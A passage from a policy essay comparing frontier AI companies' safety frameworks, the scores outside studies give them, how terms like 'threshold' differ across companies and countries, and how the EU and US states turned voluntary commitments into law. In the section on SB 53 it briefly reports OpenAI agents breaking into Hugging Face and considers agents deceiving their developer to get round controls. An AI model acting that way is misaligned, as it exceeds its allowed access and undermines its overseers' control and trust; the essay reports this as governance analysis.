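But the practice was already spreading before anyone signed the Seoul commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with its claim. Magic, one of the four companies that had published frameworks by September 2024, was not an original Seoul signatory and joined later. Companies that already planned to publish also had the least reason to refuse to sign, so some of the seven would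 probably have written a framework anyway. Later, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 gave large developers further reasons to publish.

A good test would compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The closest available comparison is with Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that neither signed nor published a framework. This is consistent with signing having made the difference, but both companies also work under a different regulatory system, with less of a habit of voluntary disclosure. The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to publish frameworks sooner, and may have led a few to publish that otherwise would not have, but nobody has shown how many.

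The frameworks also vary in content. Clause II of the Seoul commitments requires thresholds, yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development, although clause IV covers both. Cohere's has neither thresholds nor halting conditions but still counts as one of the twelve. It does cover model-weight security, deployment safeguards and oversight.

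### What the scores show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the pledges that fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. For example, the commitment on model-weight security became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights.

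They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it met the indicator, and no point if the search found nothing. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%, though Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

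If the pledges had worked as a floor, the gap between the two cohorts should have been small, because both had at least fifteen months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The White House text drew on what the largest developers were doing, so those developers had less to change.

The scores for individual commitments suggest which pressures work. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which firms have a commercial reason to do anyway. On model-weight security, the average score was about 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Customers can rarely see whether a developer protects its weights, so the market pressure that defenders count on is weak there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing private information with the government that satisfied the researchers.

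These figures measure disclosure, though, and a company can guard its weights well without describing how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the firms had not promised to publish evidence that they were complying. Some of the low scorers also barely develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The 92.2% score for watermarking is inflated, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Above all, the study has no measurement from before the pledges, so it can show how far apart the signatories were at the end of 2024 but not whether signing had changed what any of them did.

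The SaferAI ratings assess the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored them first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas.

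Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scale is deliberately demanding, so the spread between companies is more informative than the absolute scores. A company could meet the Seoul requirement to publish a framework with one that scored about a quarter as high as the best.

The ratings also allow a more realistic version of the five-developer example. The twelve overall scores average about 19%. A floor at the median would lift five frameworks and raise the average to 21.5%. If the firms above the median then relaxed to it, the average would fall to 18%, slightly below where it started, even before weighting the scores by risk.

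Like the White House study, the ratings are limited as evidence of conduct. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but it is still a reason for some caution about that score.

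The Future of Life Institute's comparison is later and broader, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba's cloud division got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

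Since the index's previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's grade had risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. This is a poor record for a floor meant to raise the weaker firms' practice. Some of the drop may come from the index's new indicators for serious incidents and military use, but those can hardly explain why the institute was still telling Mistral and Z.ai to publish a safety framework two years after they had agreed to do so at Seoul.

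The bottom of the table also gives a rough comparison of companies with and without the promise. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87. Mistral signed and scored 0.33, below DeepSeek, which did not sign and scored 0.47. Even xAI, which signed and published, scored lower than Alibaba. Five companies are too few to settle the question, and the grades cover much more than frameworks, but signing alone doesn't seem to have raised anyone's standard much.

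### Whether a floor moves the leaders

One objection accepts that standards set a floor but holds that a floor may not be enough for AI. Technical standards usually spread good practice from the leading firms to the rest, but they rarely change what the leaders do, because they are based on the leaders' own practice. In many industries this is fine, because most accidents happen at badly run firms. But the most capable AI models come from the leaders and may need precautions that no company has developed yet, which a standard based on current practice can't require. Such a standard could also slow down the firms that take it seriously while the least careful firm ignores it and catches up.

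Defenders can fairly reply to the first half of this that no company leads on everything. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic's. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five developers with the strongest models. OpenAI scored 90% for its internal advisory group, where Anthropic scored 10%. G42 scored 90% for a management committee on AI risk, where OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero. A shared text that took the best clause from each framework would commit every signatory, including the leaders, to something new.

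Setting a floor this way would be easiest for governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median only 20%. Risk committees and internal audits are routine in banking and nuclear power, so companies could adopt them without inventing anything. For the analysis of risks, the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. Companies may also not follow some of the best clauses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that firms with weaker models may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Governments could also have written the kind of text the reply describes, but the Seoul commitments ask companies to assign roles and resources and let them choose the structure.

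The defender's second reply concerns the leaders' fear of being undercut. Some of their frameworks take rivals into account. Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk a release adds relative to competitors' models. Meta's critical threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it would not apply if a rival's model could do the same. Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause alone was also about its rivals, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a collective action problem.

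In these circumstances, a floor can keep the leaders from lowering their scores. If the firm scoring 8 is unwilling to be more than three points above its weakest rival, it drops to 4 when that rival scores 1. If a standard keeps every firm at 5 or above, the leader can stay at 8, even though the standard doesn't require it.

This is probably the best argument for a floor, and it fits what the companies say about themselves. But it works only if the leaders believe their rivals are complying, and so far they have little reason to. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Published frameworks don't let one company verify another's conduct. The Paris Call offers little reassurance either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the signatories listed in Sabah's *Ülkeler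 ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) don't include Google, Meta or xAI, which are among the rivals the two would have most reason to worry about.

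## Whether company practice gives countries a common language for AI risk

Companies can't tell whether their rivals are meeting a standard unless they all understand its terms in the same way. One premise of the case for building international standards on company practice is that codifying that practice creates this shared understanding. Even a standard without penalties would then give governments and companies a common language for dangers that had no settled names a few years ago.

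A shared language has practical uses. If two companies report that their models fall below the threshold for help with biological weapons, a regulator can compare the reports only if both use the same threshold. If one country's institute repeats another's test and gets a different score, it needs to know that both ran the test the same way before it draws conclusions about the model. Countries with very different laws can also warn each other about incidents more easily if they classify them the same way. In the version of the Paris Call that the Dutch government published, signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format so that others could compare them.

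Companies can use the same word to mean different things, though, and this can mislead people. If two companies both write "threshold", a regulator may not think to ask what each one means, as they would if the terms were different.

### One term in four texts

Much of the Seoul text depends on thresholds, so the term is a good one to test. Pistillo (2025) explained in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that companies use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Seoul signatories all use thresholds in roughly this way, but they differ over what a threshold measures, what they compare it with and what happens when a model reaches it. For OpenAI and Meta, the table shows the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) examined in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

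| Text | What the threshold describes | Point of comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | An ability and, in one case, how people use the system | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Measures that Anthropic lists for itself, and a "strong argument" for safety that it recommends to all developers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An ability, at a "High" or "Critical" level | A baseline, against which OpenAI counts the added risk | Stronger safeguards |
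| Meta, 2025 | A catastrophic outcome that the model could enable | What people could do without the model, including with a rival's | Release, no release, or an end to development |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A severe risk that is unacceptable without mitigation | Each company's choice | Mitigation or, "in the extreme", no development or deployment |

Anthropic defines its weapons thresholds by whom a model could help. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also depends on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive access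 they give it. A company that lets a model run its research could therefore be past this threshold, while another that uses the same model for customer service is not.

The baseline each company uses for comparison matters just as much. Suppose a rival releases a model that can stand in for a leading weapons specialist, and Anthropic and Meta each then build a model with the same ability. Anthropic's model crosses its threshold, because Anthropic compares it with the AI of 2023. Meta's model may not cross Meta's critical threshold, because that threshold excludes threats that a rival's model already enables. A regulator could then receive reports that one model crossed its threshold and the other did not, though the two are equally dangerous.

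The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change within one company. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that passed a threshold needed a fixed set of safeguards before release. In the current version, Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

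Even careful readers can misunderstand a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one for automated AI research partly as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth in models' capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. The difference is large. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce a gain close to that.

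### The Oxford comparison with older standards

Other industries had a vocabulary for risk long before AI companies began writing safety frameworks. In a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared that vocabulary with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They relied mainly on ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. They also used ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, and a guide to writing safety into standards.

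The researchers followed the stages of risk management in those standards, from assigning responsibility and setting criteria to treating a risk. At each stage they noted where the frameworks matched the standards, fell short of them or went further. They did not score the frameworks. Because they compared documents, their findings concern what companies write, not what they do. Several of the 23 authors work for organisations that develop or promote standards, which might incline them to favour the older vocabulary, but they credit the companies on a number of points.

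The companies' frameworks and the standards have fairly similar outlines. Both make senior people responsible for risk, provide for updates, and call for comparing findings with criteria the organisation set in advance. Microsoft and Meta also consider residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, as the standards require. A risk manager from a medical-device company would probably find the structure of these frameworks familiar.

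In some areas, company frameworks go further than general risk standards. Microsoft looks first for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them, a two-step method that the standards rarely include. Several companies provide for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. Some also provide for outside testing, which is rare in the standards.

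The biggest disagreement is over what "risk" means. ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but most of the frameworks leave the word undefined and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model crosses a threshold. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, whereas AI companies mostly describe a scenario to avoid and give no such figure. Ziosi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the levels within a company's own framework represent equal risks, and comparing levels across companies is even harder.

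Frontier AI has almost no accident records, while aviation has decades of them, so a precise number for AI risk might only be a guess. The older standards also differ among themselves. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is much broader than the medical definition. Governments that rejected the companies' vocabulary would still have had to choose between these meanings and adapt them to AI.

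"Evaluation" is a more avoidable source of confusion. In the ISO standards, risk evaluation follows risk analysis and means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For an AI company, a model evaluation is a test, which would be part of the analysis under the standards. An official trained on ISO 31000 who reads that a company has completed its evaluations could conclude that somebody has judged the risk acceptable, when the company has only finished its tests.

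### What the government institutes agreed

Government institutes have made the most progress towards common terms for the tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in 2024 under a different name, as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates it. Members met companies and researchers in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published eight points of agreement in February 2026.

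AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members' points of agreement. Among other things, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also report each evaluation separately, state their uncertainty and consider how a model performs in different languages. The members listed five open questions, including whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. A threshold depends on such a theory, because without one a test score cannot show how close a model is to being dangerous.

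The consensus also owes a good deal to the American institute. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the institute, called it a "preliminary consensus" that reflected many of the institute's efforts, including its draft practices for automated benchmarks. NIST added that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. Its useful rule for comparing models is that evaluators should always grade answers in the same way but may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do. The guide also lists conflicting terms. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls capability elicitation. The network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call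 that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

But the guide's glossary has no entry for capability thresholds, and its scope excludes interpreting results, testing safeguards and studying how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold depends on that kind of help. Two institutes could follow the guide, get the same score for the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

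The network is working on some of the gaps. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further common problems, particularly in testing agents. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the network by Canada's institute, proposes principles for reporting results that developers, governments and independent researchers could all use. It also argues for withholding sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets. This is sensible, but it will make the most important tests among the hardest for another country to repeat.

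The institutes' work gives mixed support to the idea that company practice provides countries with a common language for AI risk. Some of the clearest shared terms, such as reproducibility and external validity (whether a result holds outside the test), come from the science of measurement, and the EU's code of practice also uses them. Companies joined the discussions, but governments could probably have agreed on these terms without copying any company's framework.

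### The same terms in China

The words have also spread to China, which did not sign the Paris Call. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", beyond which the risk is unacceptable. The yellow lines resemble the early triggers in Anthropic's first policy. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names two benchmarks for testing it, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. This red line is easier to apply abroad because testers in other countries can run the same benchmarks, even if they would have worded the line differently.

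Chinese companies have adopted the general method in looser terms. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. A July 2025 update added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields".

"Safety assessment" can mean something quite different in China, however. Under rules from 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass an assessment before release, showing among other things that their models uphold core socialist values and avoid discrimination. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, including content safety and commercial fairness. A foreign regulator cannot conclude from a pass that anyone tested whether the model could help build a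 weapon. TC260, the committee behind the standard, does include weapons proliferation and loss of control in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework, but that framework is not binding.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies, though not always between countries. California's use of the word seems closer to China's than to that of Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. Zhang and colleagues count an AI incident as a catastrophe if it could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with both China's disaster-relief plan and California's SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and states that it does not adopt the definition in any statute.

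The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the best recent sign that the terms have spread. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as researchers from Britain and France. It does not represent any institution's position. It recommends "dangerous capability evaluations" before release, with "capability thresholds" set in advance, for risks that may be widespread and hard to reverse. But its table of key terms defines neither phrase.

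### Harms that do not fit a threshold

Critics worry that a vocabulary taken from companies favours the risks that companies already measure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria are nearly the same but omit "measurable". Discriminatory hiring would probably fail these criteria because it isn't new, and a slow loss of entry-level jobs might fail because it is neither sudden nor easy to attribute to one model. Governments that adopt the term "frontier risk" from these frameworks may also adopt the companies' decisions about which risks to leave out.

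This effect can be unintentional. NAAIMES warns that automating a test can push evaluators towards whatever machines can easily score, at the expense of what they want to know. The Paris Call singles out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and does not mention discrimination or employment. Anthropic points out that its framework was never meant to cover everything, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. That is a fair defence of Anthropic, but governments drew much more on the frameworks than on the usage policies when they wrote the international texts.

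Defenders can reply that governments can extend the terms to other risks. The EU's code, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but adds harmful manipulation of human behaviour. Developers who follow it have to set risk tiers for manipulation based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The EU has therefore applied the idea of a threshold, which began with dangers such as biological weapons, to a harm that is partly social.

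This reply works for harms that a tester can observe in a model. An evaluator can measure how well a chatbot changes people's minds, but whether AI leaves graduates without work depends on employers, wages and the wider economy as well as the model. The World Internet Conference lists information integrity, employment and education among its concerns, but recognises this difference by recommending monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up slowly. A common language for those harms would need terms that company frameworks do not supply. ISO 31000 already has some of them, since it includes effects on communities and vulnerable groups among the things organisations should consider.

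### Common or only similar

Pistillo notes that the UK government, in guidance issued around the Bletchley summit, recommended that companies define thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. This is a good test of whether a threshold is clear enough, and the shared vocabulary does not pass it yet. Observers in London, Beijing and San Francisco would agree that help with biological weapons is a danger and that developers should test for it before release. But even with the same test results, they might not agree on whether a particular model had met the threshold.

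Companies sometimes struggle to apply their own definitions. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". For now, companies' vocabularies are similar but not shared. A government can use them to raise a concern with another government, but a regulator cannot use them to rank two companies on what they report.

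Pistillo proposes that bodies such as ISO define a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it became dangerous. Companies could then cite the same list in their frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among its members. These skills should be easier to define and test than "significant help" with a weapon. But ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic added, clarified or revised thresholds in March 2025, April 2026 and May 2026. A fixed list could be out of date before most countries had adopted it, and a list that changed as often as Anthropic's thresholds would be hard to write into law.

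## Whether governments can harden a voluntary text into law

Developers keep revising their thresholds, but several legislatures have passed laws requiring them to have thresholds. Defenders of the Seoul commitments count on laws like these. If a voluntary text is weak when companies sign it, much of its value lies in the law that might follow.

### What would count as a ratchet

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back. A series of rules works like a ratchet if later steps add duties to the existing ones and something stops anyone from removing those duties afterwards.

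A government can add duties by requiring something new, covering more companies, or attaching penalties to what companies used to do by choice. It can therefore harden a voluntary text into law without changing what companies are supposed to do.

Turning a voluntary text into law has to make its commitments harder to reverse, though not impossible, since a parliament can repeal almost any law. Anthropic can revise its safety framework with the approval of its own board, whereas California normally needs both houses of its legislature and the governor to change a statute.

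Whether a step adds duties also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a company has promised ten safeguards, and a new law makes six of them compulsory where none were before. Companies then have six more legal duties. But the law leaves out four of the promised safeguards, and the company may find those easier to drop once it can point out that it obeys the law. Defenders of voluntary texts tend to emphasize the new duties, while critics tend to focus on the omitted safeguards.

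### Four routes from a promise to a legal duty

The most direct route is a statute that takes a practice leading companies already follow, makes it compulsory for a defined group of companies, and lets an official penalise those that don't comply. California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe published safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had adopted voluntarily. The legislature gave uneven reporting as its reason for making them mandatory.

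A regulator's code works less directly. The legislature passes broad duties, such as assessing serious risks, and experts or officials then write a code that explains how companies can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code as evidence that it complies with the law, while one that doesn't has to convince the regulator some other way. The EU chose this route for the most capable AI models.

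Courts can harden a practice through negligence law, without new legislation. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Wildeford, drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that judges often decide what was reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it, a developer that skipped the test would have trouble defending itself, even if the practice was not universal.

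American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a whole industry careless. A court could therefore require more of developers than any of them does now, but only after someone had been harmed, and safety frameworks mostly concern harms too serious to wait for. Negligence law also doesn't reliably keep standards from slipping. If the leading developers all drop a safeguard, a claimant will find it harder to argue that reasonable companies use it.

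A government can also take action against companies that break their public promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safety measure it doesn't carry out may be deceiving its customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this could add some enforcement to the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

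Cato also lists gaps in the accord, which doesn't settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. A new developer that never signed has made no promise that it could break. Courts might treat the accord as an industry custom that binds everyone, but Cato expects that to take time.

An agency that polices deception also can't stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise. In 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that the company removed the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. People who had relied on the promise could complain, but Google had not lied about the change. Companies that promise a lot and leave those promises on their websites have the most to fear from this kind of enforcement.

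### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Legislators worded these duties broadly because the technology was new, and left the details to a code of practice.

The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it in working groups organised by the Commission's AI Office, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The companies influenced the text but did not write it, although its central requirement, a "Safety and Security Framework", closely resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

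Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. If Meta offers such models in the EU, it must still obey the AI Act and, as Zhang and colleagues explain, show by other means that it does.

The code adds detail that the Seoul commitments lack. A provider must estimate when it might build a model beyond its highest risk tier, so that the authorities can prepare. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

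The drafters argued most about outside evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, companies objected that making it compulsory went further than the Act. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation, but exempts providers if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they can't find adequate experts. The second exemption is more worrying, because a company that doesn't want to be evaluated has little reason to search hard for experts.

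A company that leaves the voluntary code must still comply with the EU AI Act, which only the EU's legislators can amend. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then, a company that ignored the duties mainly risked its reputation and later penalties.

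Four months is too short to tell how the Commission will use these powers. The Act also protects its four broad duties better than the details, since a future edition of the code could loosen the exceptions or lengthen the deadlines without a change to the Act. Even so, the EU has done more than any other government to meet both conditions of a ratchet for frontier AI.

### What three American states enacted

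In the US, mainly states have hardened voluntary texts into law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules. In the table, an "operation" is one arithmetic step in training a model.

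| | EU (AI Act and code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of models that took at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million |
| Outside checks | Evaluation by outsiders, with exceptions | Company describes its approach to using them | Company describes its approach to using them | Annual independent audit |
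| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The duty to comply is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments. A company that departed from its framework used to face criticism, and can now face a civil penalty in California. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California can therefore punish broken promises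 without relying on the FTC.

SB 53 requires developers to tell the government more than many company frameworks do. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and normally send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly, and loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have hurt anyone, so the law would probably not have required a report on that ground. The attack might have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, but even then the law excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

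SB 53 also leaves out the Seoul commitments' promise to stop (clause IV). The law requires developers to explain how they review risks before deployment, but it does not require them to hold a model back. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, but legislators removed that requirement before the act became law. The promise to stop is one of the four safeguards, out of ten, that were left voluntary.

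Illinois added the most. From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, a company must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, reply to those employees monthly, and brief officers and directors quarterly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York has no whistleblower protections.

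Illinois has gone beyond ordinary practice by requiring an annual outside audit with a published result, which few company frameworks come close to. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Because the Act requires each company to follow a framework it wrote itself, an auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules more easily than one whose rules are weak.

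Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that lawmakers must first decide what an audit should measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His industry has an interest in delay, but he is right that without a standard, an auditor can only check a company against its own commitments.

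The state laws also apply to fewer models than the EU's rules. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's lower threshold would cover about six times as many. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the count above 10²⁶ is probably too low, but the difference in coverage is still large.

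### One comparison and two readings

CSIS compared nine texts as of June 2026. Six were state bills, including the three that became law and California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The others were the EU code's chapter on safety and security, the Seoul commitments and a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine included a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication, but they differed widely on who was covered, which risks counted and what a company had to do about them.

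The most important finding for the ratchet is that the most demanding American bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have put obligations on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

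A defender can point out that the laws that passed were built on what companies already did. California legislators could argue that a safety framework was practical because several developers had published one. Without that example, SB 53 might have failed like SB 1047, and the state could not penalise a developer that ignores its own framework.

A critic can use the same finding to argue that company practice set the upper limit on what the laws require. CSIS traces how two of the laws lost their requirement for outside evaluation. The first version of RAISE had this requirement, but it was dropped after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. Both states now require developers to describe their approach to outside assessment, but do not require them to use it. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect",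 because once California had settled on a light law, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

CSIS's evidence isn't enough to settle which reading is right. Six bills are a small sample, and the heavier ones differed from the lighter ones in timing, sponsors and the number of industries they affected. Companies also lobbied on all of them. Showing that company practice helped SB 53 pass, or that it kept the law weak, would require knowing what the legislature would have done if no developer had published a framework. CSIS also wants Congress to build on the state laws, so it has some reason to stress what the texts have in common.

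Illinois is the best evidence against a permanent lock-in. In 2026 it enacted a duty that lawmakers in California and New York had dropped in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that neither of those states has an equivalent. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A defender of building standards on developers' own practices would say that companies used to publishing frameworks were ready to accept someone checking them.

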